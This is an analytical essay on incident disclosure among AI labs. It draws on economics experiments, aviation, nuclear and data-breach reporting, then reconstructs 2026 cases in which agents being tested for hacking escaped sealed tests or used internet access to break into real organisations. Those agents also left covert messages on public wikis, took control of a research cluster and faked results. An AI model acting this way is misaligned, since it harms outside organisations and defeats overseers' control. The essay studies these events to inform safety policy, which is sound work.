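Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment, which paid five cents a token, and a shared one, which paid well until the group put in too much. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the shared investment, but the Nash equilibrium was 64. After each round, players learned only the group's total. Groups whose members had 10 tokens each earned 37% of the possible gain over using only the safe investment. Groups whose members had 25 tokens each, and so could overuse the shared investment far more, did slightly worse than if they had put nothing in it.

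After ten rounds, the researchers let some groups talk face to face before each further round. Players then returned to their terminals and chose in private, and still saw only the total. Standard theory treats such talk as irrelevant, because nobody can enforce a promise. But the 10-token groups now achieved nearly all of the possible gain, and players broke their agreements in only 19 of 368 cases. When a group's total was too high, members scolded the unknown culprit, who often fell back into line. The 25-token groups improved too, though they did better still when they could combine talk with fines:

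| 25-token groups | Share of possible gain | After paying for fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk or fines | –3% | – |
| Talk before each round | 62% | – |
| Fines without talk | 39% | No improvement |
| One discussion, then fines | 85% | 69% |

In the versions with fines, players saw what each member had invested and could pay to reduce that member's earnings. They used fines more than theory predicts, mostly against those who overinvested. Some players who had been fined apparently took revenge on the most restrained players, whom they suspected of fining them.

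In a final version, experienced players could design their own system of fines. Four of six groups agreed on one and achieved 93% of the possible gain, while the other two achieved 56%. Because the groups chose whether to adopt fines, those that did may have been more cooperative from the start.

These results qualify the lesson about precision. Groups that saw only a total but could talk did better than groups that saw every member's choice but could only impose fines. The two versions differ in more than one way, so they don't show that individual data are useless. They do show that a group can manage with coarse information if its members can agree on what the figures should be. In AI terms, the players disclosed their plans to everyone affected, at once and in the same room, so no warning could get lost as it could in Rubinstein's game.

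Later experiments support the earlier finding about talk better than the one about fines. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes an experiment by a team that included Ostrom, in which players gathered tokens on a screen. Talk raised the group's results, but costly fines did not. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that fines made no difference whether or not players could also talk, which conflicts with the earlier gains from combining the two.

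### A race between two companies

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, in a game much closer to the racing models. Each player ran a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In each round, safe development moved a company forward one step, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The company that got furthest won 100 points, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

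The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players who disliked risk would play unsafe less often, but the data supported neither prediction. Their main results come from analyses they had not planned. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

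The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe if both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policymakers could reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour through transparency, monitoring and credible commitments. Their experiment does not test the effect of transparency, because every player could see the rival's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. It does show that people with this information can still end up copying unsafe conduct. In another experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*) also gave all players complete information, but varied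 their starting positions.

### From paid players to AI labs

The experiments resemble the AI industry in that a few parties strongly affect one another, but even small differences in the number of parties matter. Huck and colleagues report that in experiments where firms choose how much to produce, two firms often collude, three rarely do and four almost never do. Aoyagi and Fréchette's students played in pairs, so their results may overstate how much five or six labs would cooperate.

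The stakes differ much more. The players in Berlin earned an average of 29 marks for about 90 minutes, and the Ohio students earned between $20 and $37. Ostrom's players broke 5% of their agreements when they had 10 tokens and 13% when they had 25, which hints at the effect of larger temptations, though the difference was only cents. AI labs also have lawyers, analysts and months to think, which might protect them from naive imitation. But Huck and colleagues' players had a calculator that told them the best response, and many copied the leader anyway.

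The games also leave out most of the people whom AI could harm. Ostrom's groups shared all the benefits of cooperation among themselves, and in Fernández Domingos and Han's race, only the player who took a risk could be harmed by it. Labs could therefore agree to test less and still count as cooperating perfectly by the standards of these experiments.

Finally, the players did not have to judge whether the information was honest. Even when Aoyagi and Fréchette made the signal noisy, the noise was random and no player could bias it. AI labs, however, write their own disclosures, and a lab that has cut its testing has a reason to make its report look precise and reassuring.

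## What disclosure did in other industries

Incident disclosure would be worth the trouble only if AI labs learned from the failures disclosed. Researchers have used records of bank collapses and rocket explosions, which rivals usually hear about, to study whether organisations learn from them. The stakes are much higher than in laboratory experiments, where players can lose a few dollars if they misjudge one another.

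### Learning from other firms' failures

Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied whether American commercial banks learned from the failures and near-failures of other banks and of thrifts, which are savings institutions that mainly make home loans. Lessons from troubled banks and thrifts in the same local market improved a bank's chances of survival more than lessons from elsewhere. Banks may also do better after a local failure because they have one fewer competitor. This is less of a problem with near-failures, because the troubled bank stays in business.

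Neighbouring banks lend to similar people in the same economy, so one bank's mistake is a good guide to what could go wrong at another. Frontier labs are all neighbours in this sense, because they build similar models and sell them in much the same markets.

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004 and found that organisations learned more from their failures than from their successes, and that knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly. This is only indirect evidence about learning from rivals, since an organisation knows far more about its own failures than about its rivals'. The finding also comes from a field where failures are hard to conceal, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), whereas a lab can easily conceal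 a failure in its internal testing.

A near miss probably teaches less than a disaster. Madsen and Desai found that the size of a failure influenced how well organisations learned, and according to the university's summary, those that fail spectacularly often do better in the long run. This may be partly because disasters are studied more intensively. After the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven were lost in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Few near misses are investigated that thoroughly. Madsen still advises organisations to learn from smaller and cheaper mistakes, as Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts*. Near misses are more common than disasters and nobody dies in them, so they could teach more in total if somebody collected and studied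 them.

### Confidential reports in aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

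The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so it funds the space agency NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works:

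1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of an unsafe event or a hazard. The sender's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pass reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These reports keep their names.
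3. If a report describes a serious hazard, NASA removes identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport.
4. For reports that deserve more study, an analyst may phone the sender with questions. The analysts combine reports of the same event and classify them in standard categories.
5. NASA returns the strip to the sender as a dated receipt, keeps no copy of it and destroys the original report.
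6. The anonymous account goes into a public database, and some accounts appear in a monthly newsletter.

The sender needs the receipt because the report brings limited immunity. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they reported the event to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and had no other violation on record in the previous five years. Crimes, accidents and cases that reveal incompetence do not qualify. A pilot who flies too low by mistake therefore has a selfish reason to report it. Some proposals would extend AI laws to near misses and add a similar legal promise, known as a safe harbour.

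Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to about 8,800 a month in 2023. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In response to a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge the painted "X" on the closed pavement and move it closer to the runway edge.

The growth in reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) shows that people trust its promise of confidentiality. It is poor evidence that the system made flying safer, because there is no otherwise similar country or period without the system to compare. NASA calls the number of accidents the system has prevented "unknowable", and its *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. NASA also cannot order repairs, so the system's effect depends on what the recipients of the reports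 do.

Sometimes those who receive safety information do too little with it. On January 29, 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* reports that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there. The FAA neither analysed the data sufficiently nor acted in time, and did not follow recommendations from its own local controllers. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the weaknesses were visible in the data long before the accident. The NTSB included the failure to review available data regularly in the probable cause.

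The 1974 warning did not reach the pilots who needed it, but before the 2025 collision the warnings had reached the agency that could have moved the helicopter route. The collision is strong evidence that disclosure is not sufficient, even in the industry that has probably done the most to encourage it. It also shows that a regulator may need its own deadlines for analysing the information it receives.

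### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

Pilots mostly disclose incidents, while American nuclear operators also disclose their safety practices to one another. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in Atlanta, though no law required it to.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes the arrangement as self-regulation through peer review. Operators help write performance objectives and commit to meeting them, and the institute sends inspectors to each plant to check whether it does. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says the inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look for problems. The industry gave the institute ample authority to press the owner of a plant that falls short to improve. An owner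 could leave in theory, but Devanney says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The commission keeps its legal powers, and each operator remains solely responsible for running its plant safely.

Nuclear operators accepted this because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal nuclear liability law, also makes them share the cost of a large accident, which Devanney calls a "suicide pact". Like Klein's skaters, each operator protects itself by watching the others. Frontier labs don't share liability this way. A serious accident at one lab might bring strict rules for all of them, but a smaller one might just send its customers to a rival.

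It is hard to say how much the institute contributed to safety. In 2009 the industry representative Marvin Fertel told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from an American commercial nuclear plant had injured no member of the public in more than 50 years. That record includes some two decades before the institute existed. The government also raised its own standards after Three Mile Island, so even a clear improvement after 1979 would not show whether the institute or the government had caused it.

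### Concrete prices in Denmark

In October 1993 the Danish Competition Council decided to help people who buy ready-mixed concrete. Suppliers published list prices but gave each customer a confidential discount, typically of a quarter or more. The council collected invoice prices from 18 plants in three regions and began to publish them, plant by plant, about once a quarter. It expected builders to use the figures to shop around. Instead, average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, while inflation was 1–2%, as Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) showed in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*

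Concrete keeps for only about two hours in a mixer lorry, so a plant can serve customers up to about 20 miles away, and most customers can choose among fewer than five plants. The same few suppliers therefore compete year after year. They gave secret discounts, which Stigler had described as an obstacle to collusion, and the council's figures removed the secrecy.

The figures for Aarhus fit this explanation closely. The council published its first prices on April 8, 1994, and its second set on July 5. Prices at the four plants studied there rose by 20–25% between April and July. At first, the plants' prices differed from their average by as much as 30%, but by the end they differed by only 2–4%, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

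Albaek and colleagues considered other causes of the price rise. Construction was recovering from a recession, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity. In 1987 they had used only about 41% of their capacity while producing more than one and a half times as much as in 1994. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where only half the plants were in the published sample, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. The study lacks prices from before January 1994 and from regions where the council published nothing, so it cannot rule out every other cause. The council stopped publishing in December 1996, after finding that list and actual prices had converged only because actual prices rose.

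The suppliers' trade association probably could not have produced the same effect. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm with a reason to give secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them. The council's figures came from invoices, so the suppliers could believe them. Verification made the disclosure more useful, and the suppliers were the recipients who gained.

The opposite happened in the Berlin experiment, where players who saw individual results competed harder. But the concrete suppliers set prices, and in the Berlin groups that set prices the information made no significant difference. Firms that expect to compete for years may also understand better than students that undercutting one another is unprofitable.

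A reliable bulletin of how long each lab spends on testing could work like the bulletin of concrete prices. It would help the labs slow down if they all want to test for longer but fear that their rivals won't, and it would also help them settle on less testing if they all prefer that. Reliable information lets a few rivals do what suits them jointly, whether or not it suits everyone else.

### Notices about stolen data

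Since 2003, US states have passed laws that require organisations to notify people whose personal data they have lost or exposed. Legislators expected these incident disclosures to help people protect themselves against identity theft, for example by blocking new credit in their names, and to lead firms to improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment. Because the states passed their laws at different times, researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one.

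In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used consumers' reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the reduction at 5.7%, with a range of uncertainty from about 2% to 10%. That version also showed a fall about a year after a law took effect but no clear effect after eighteen months, and stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

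Consumers and firms reacted less to breach disclosures than legislators had hoped. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of 163,000 consumers accepted free credit monitoring. The owner of the retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach of more than 47 million customer records, but its quarterly profit was 47% higher a year later. Breach disclosure laws could not prevent most identity theft, since surveys traced only 12% to 35% of it to firms.

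Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, tested which provisions of these laws affected identity theft reports. For each state that adopted a provision, he combined other states into a control group whose reports had followed the same path before adoption, then compared the two afterwards. Each row below is a separate estimate, so the effects can't be added together.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
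|---|---|
| Firms must notify the people affected | –5.6% |
| Firms must also notify a state regulator | –9.6% |
| Firms must also notify credit reporting agencies | –7.7% |
| Firms must meet a fixed deadline | –9.3% |
| The law covers encrypted data stolen with its key | –11.5% |
| People can sue | –3.4% |
| Firms must report even breaches they judge low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari concludes that it helps to inform organisations with more expertise and resources than the average consumer. For AI, this suggests that reporting an incident to a capable regulator may do more than notifying the public. The last row appears to support the Frontier Model Forum's warning that broad reporting duties bury the serious cases. But an earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found the reverse for low-risk breaches, deadlines and encrypted data, so the evidence on these details is weak.

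Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws made firms more secure. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no fall in data misuse over the longer term. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found significantly fewer breaches, and found that firms were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weak controls. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled".

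Breach disclosure laws are hard to evaluate partly because they can increase the number of known breaches without increasing the actual number, since firms have to reveal what they used to hide. Romanosky and colleagues therefore measured identity theft instead. Judging an AI reporting law by the number of incidents reported will run into the same problem, because a rise in the first year could mean that labs are failing more often or hiding less.

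### Few firms, fast change and unexplained failures

According to NASA, other professions in the United States have copied the aviation system, including healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity. In a 2021 presentation on cybersecurity, NASA summed up the system's principles as voluntary, confidential, independent and non-punitive. These could apply to AI labs, but confidentiality would be harder to provide. Airline and air taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports in February 2026, so a report with no names on it could have come from thousands of people. Only a handful of labs build frontier models, and a detailed account of how an unreleased model misbehaved might reveal which lab built it. The FAA's immunity also protects a person's licence, whereas an engineer at an AI lab may worry more about the employer than the regulator, and the employer would want protection for the company.

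Peer inspection would also be harder for AI labs to copy. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so an inspector from another utility was no threat. An inspector from a rival lab might learn how to build a better product, a problem much like the one Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. An institute with its own staff would reduce the danger, but it would need people with recent experience, many of whom work at the labs.

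AI also changes faster than most of these industries. The approach to Dulles was the same in December 1974 as it had been six weeks earlier, so a warning issued then would still have been accurate. A lab may replace a model within months, so a report on one trick that defeats its safeguards may soon be out of date. Advice about how to run tests or where to store an agent's logs should last longer. Most states that set a deadline for breach notices allow 45, 60 or 90 days, which would be too long for a lab planning to release a similar model next month. NASA's five working days for a first reading of a report would suit AI better.

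Pilots and investigators also largely agree on what causes accidents, and NASA's analysts have standard categories for errors such as misunderstanding a clearance. An AI lab can often describe what a model did but not explain why, so a rival that reads the description cannot tell whether its own model has the same fault. Sending the test with the report, as Alder did with Birch, partly solves this, because Birch can run the test without knowing the cause. But if Birch then trains its agent until it passes, the cause may still be there, and the test will no longer reveal it.

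## How labs and governments reacted to the AI incidents disclosed in 2026

In July 2026, an AI lab read a rival's account of a failure, searched its own records for something similar and found it by the next day, although nobody could yet explain why the rival's models had behaved as they did. Both failures happened during tests of how well models can hack. These tests are usually "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In several of the tests, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

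Over the next three months, labs, a government institute, journalists and website owners published many more cases. Nearly all of these were incident disclosures, and most include dates, so readers can check who learned what from whom.

### From one intrusion to three more

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that it had detected and stopped an intrusion earlier that week. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents ran the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model powered them.

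OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. On July 19, its security monitoring flagged unusual activity in its network, and the next day its investigators linked this to the intrusion at Hugging Face. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack during a hacking test with reduced safeguards. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI used only for research.

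According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Staff rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Before the 1974 crash near Dulles, the warning had stayed inside another airline, but at OpenAI a warning failed to reach the people who needed it within the same company.

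Anthropic began its own search on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It looked for evidence that Claude, its family of models, had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the sequence:

- **July 23.** Anthropic starts the review, finds suspicious records and stops all its hacking tests.
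- **July 24.** It has identified three incidents, in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations.
- **July 27.** It notifies the organisations and the contractor that ran the tests.
- **July 30.** It publishes its findings and encourages other labs to do similar reviews.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them, or about one in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

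### One contractor behind four labs' cases

All three of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run by Irregular, a security company that tests models for several labs. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. It treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic says neither company knew this until the review.

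Other labs had the same problem. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a similar test, and that related incidents had occurred at other labs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its own case on August 4. Meta confirmed a case on August 5, after the news site The Information reported it, according to *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, a running log by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

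Google was the last lab to disclose its incidents. On September 18, after the Wall Street Journal learned of them, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an Irregular spokesperson who said that the same security issues were behind the other labs' cases and that Irregular had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google had therefore known for about seven weeks. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (Irish Times, 2026) reported that Google did not think public disclosure was required. According to Willison, Google's reasons were that the model did not harm the companies and ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the target was real.

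Google had a reasonable case. It contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, so the people who could fix the problem already knew about it. No state law required a report. Irregular had already warned the other labs, so they probably lost little practical information.

But by staying silent, Google withheld evidence about how models behave when a test goes wrong. Anthropic had found that the oldest of its three models kept attacking after recognising that the target was real, while the newest stopped. It warned that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behave better. Google's cases, in which the model stopped every time, would have doubled the number of incidents.

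Separate announcements also made it harder for the public to see the common cause. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) argues that what looked like four labs losing control of four models was substantially one problem at one supplier. A joint account in early August could have made this clear. Irregular was the only party that knew about all four labs, but a contractor presumably cannot publish its clients' failures without asking them. The misconfigured tests don't explain every incident, however. OpenAI's models got out of a test that was sealed, and the agents in the next case had internet access by design.

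### The British institute's test

On July 28, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its researchers linked them to "a few connected behaviors", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), so the count overstates the number of separate problems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence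 of real harm.

Irregular's tests had internet access by mistake, but AISI had deliberately allowed it in its own tests, to see what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

AISI ran these tests between July 25 and July 28, starting four days after OpenAI's announcement. Although AISI is a government body whose expert staff follow such news, it did not change its plans in time. It later wrote that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI's announcement may also have drawn attention to a different problem. It described an escape from a sealed test, so the obvious response was to check that test environments were properly sealed, but AISI's agents already had internet access.

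By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5, which AISI was about to test, had attacked real systems during an earlier test. Neither Anthropic's nor AISI's account mentions a warning to AISI. A warning that day would have given AISI time to restrict internet access before its test began.

### Cases that outsiders found

In early September, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages on publicly editable wikis. About a week later, three of them reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

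The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated whether similar incidents had occurred on its own sites. On October 5 it reported that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits, had tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool, and may have contributed to disruptions (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). According to Willison, the edits apparently began on May 12, a day after the first ones on a wiki that the researchers had found, so the traces had been on Wikimedia's systems for almost five months before the foundation reported them.

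The labs also continued to disclose incidents. By October 16, OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). AISI's count of 19 actions is the same by coincidence. On October 9, Anthropic described cases in which its agents had filled in forms on websites it did not name. Two sources told the New York Times that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

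### Disclosures, reactions and delays

The table pairs each disclosure with the reaction that followed. The last column gives the time from disclosure to reaction, not from the incident, which often happened months before the disclosure.

| Disclosure | Recipient | Reaction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face reports an intrusion by unknown AI agents (July 16) | Public and police | OpenAI connects the intrusion with its own alert (July 20) | 4 days |
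| OpenAI announces that its models were responsible (July 21) | Public | Anthropic starts searching its test runs (July 23) | 2 days |
| The same announcement | Public | Two members of the US Congress introduce a bill (July 23) | 2 days |
| Anthropic reports its three incidents (July 27) | Irregular | Irregular informs OpenAI of a similar case (July 29) | 2 days |
| Irregular reports OpenAI's case (July 29) | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes it (August 4) | 6 days |
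| Irregular reports Meta's case (late July) | Meta | Meta confirms it after a press report (August 5) | About a week |
| Irregular reports Google's cases (late July) | Google | Google confirms them after a press report (September 18) | About 7 weeks |
| AISI reports two actions by OpenAI's model (August 3) | OpenAI | OpenAI publishes them (August 4) | 1 day |
| AISI publishes its findings (August 4) | Public | Anthropic tightens its rules for outside testers (by September 1) | Up to 4 weeks |
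| Researchers report OpenAI's agents on public wikis (early September) | Public | Wikimedia publishes the results of its own search (October 5) | About a month |

The shortest delay was one day, when OpenAI published what AISI had told it about GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI released its own report the same day, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter quiet. Anthropic's search, Irregular's warning to OpenAI and the bill in Congress each took two days. The two longest delays before an admission ended only when journalists had the story.

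### Details that others could use

OpenAI's announcement that a model in a sealed test had reached the internet gave Anthropic a sign to look for in its own records. Anthropic could search for that sign without knowing why OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. If it had instead read 1,000 of its runs at random, it would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six relevant runs.

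The sign was useful because it was general, and a description of a symptom can lead a rival to a different cause. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw in outside software, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection that should not have been open, so a search for OpenAI's exact fault would have found nothing at Anthropic. Alder's test in the earlier example has the same weakness, since it shows Birch only whether its agent has the fault that Alder found.

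Other details in the disclosures could help particular recipients:

- **The contractor's name.** Once Anthropic had named Irregular, any other client could ask about its own tests, and reporters knew which labs to call.
- **The fictional names.** In cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, an invented target in the exercise shared its name with a real company or website. Anyone who writes such tests can check the names in minutes, once they know that it matters.
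- **Missing instructions.** Anthropic had not told Claude where it could and could not look for the hidden data, and AISI had not told its agents what they could use the internet for. Both now think that clearer instructions might have helped.
- **The software flaw.** OpenAI reported this privately to JFrog, the company that makes the software, because publishing it first would have helped attackers. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI's staff with finding eight flaws, according to Willison.

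Hugging Face may have benefited from its first disclosure. In it, the company complained that leading commercial models had refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it had used an open model instead. Five days later, OpenAI said it had admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders access to its models' hacking skills.

Website owners could do little with OpenAI's August report. It explained that agents had left messages for one another on outside systems, but its example used a made-up web address. Independent researchers named real sites, which gave Wikimedia something to compare with its own records.

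### Whether disclosure caused the reactions

There is good evidence that OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review. The dates suggest that the other disclosures also prompted one another, but the evidence for this is weaker. Anthropic says that it began its review because of the announcement and commends OpenAI for publishing, and a company has little reason to invent credit for a competitor. Anthropic also searched for the behaviour that OpenAI had described, and the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. A private warning from Irregular is unlikely to have prompted the review instead, because by Anthropic's account Irregular did not know about the problem until Anthropic found it.

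Private warnings from Irregular explain what the other labs did next. Irregular told OpenAI about its case on July 29, one day before Anthropic's public post, and seems to have told Meta and Google directly too. The post may still have made it harder for them to stay silent, though Google did so anyway.

However, the private warnings probably depended on an earlier public disclosure. OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told its other clients. Without the announcement, the open connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Irregular was also investigating on its own, and the news about Hugging Face might have led it to the same discovery without Anthropic. There is no way to tell how much sooner the labs learned of the connection because of Anthropic's review.

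The timing of AISI's case was a coincidence. AISI discovered the problem through its own monitoring, and would presumably have done so if no lab had published anything. The labs' example may have influenced its decision to publish a full account a week later, but AISI also had its own reasons to be open, as a public body whose job is to report risks.

The larger difficulty is that outsiders can see only what somebody disclosed. A lab that searched its records and found nothing looks the same as one that found something and kept quiet, or one that never searched. For seven weeks, Google appeared to have nothing to report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.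 Nobody knows what share of all such incidents this is. As with data breaches, a rising count may mean only that people are looking harder. It would help if labs also published searches that found nothing, along with how many runs they covered.

### Pauses and a bill

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that Anthropic temporarily paused high-risk tests and some reinforcement learning, and tightened its requirements for outside testers such as AISI. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or training. After its agents breached an Australian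 Medicare portal, it added monitoring that lets staff stop training immediately.

These pauses are weak evidence against the shared catastrophic risk model's prediction that no competitor would stop on its own, however frightening the evidence. Both pauses were partial, and both labs had private reasons for them. OpenAI was protecting itself as well as the public, because its agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters. The pauses also do not show that the labs were adjusting to each other, since each had incidents of its own. Anthropic seems to have wanted more than separate pauses, since it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" by which labs could slow down together.

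Legislators reacted quickly to one public disclosure. On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US Congress, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. The bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their models, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A shutdown switch would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could already stop its tests but did not know that it needed to.

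AISI, by contrast, could change its own practice. It is now adding finer controls on internet access to its hacking tests, along with monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

### The limits of the outside inquiry

On August 26, OpenAI published its technical report on the attack, and outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published theirs. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators were allowed to examine.

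On July 29 they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had proposed for any such inquiry: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The agreement left out several other matters:

- the agents' unauthorised messages during training since May, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13
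- how the behaviour arose in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident and planned its repairs

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, where they received about 1,300 records of agents' activity and interviewed nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could not run the model that had done most of the damage, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the inquiry. The investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from a few removals they point out. One of those removals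 concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

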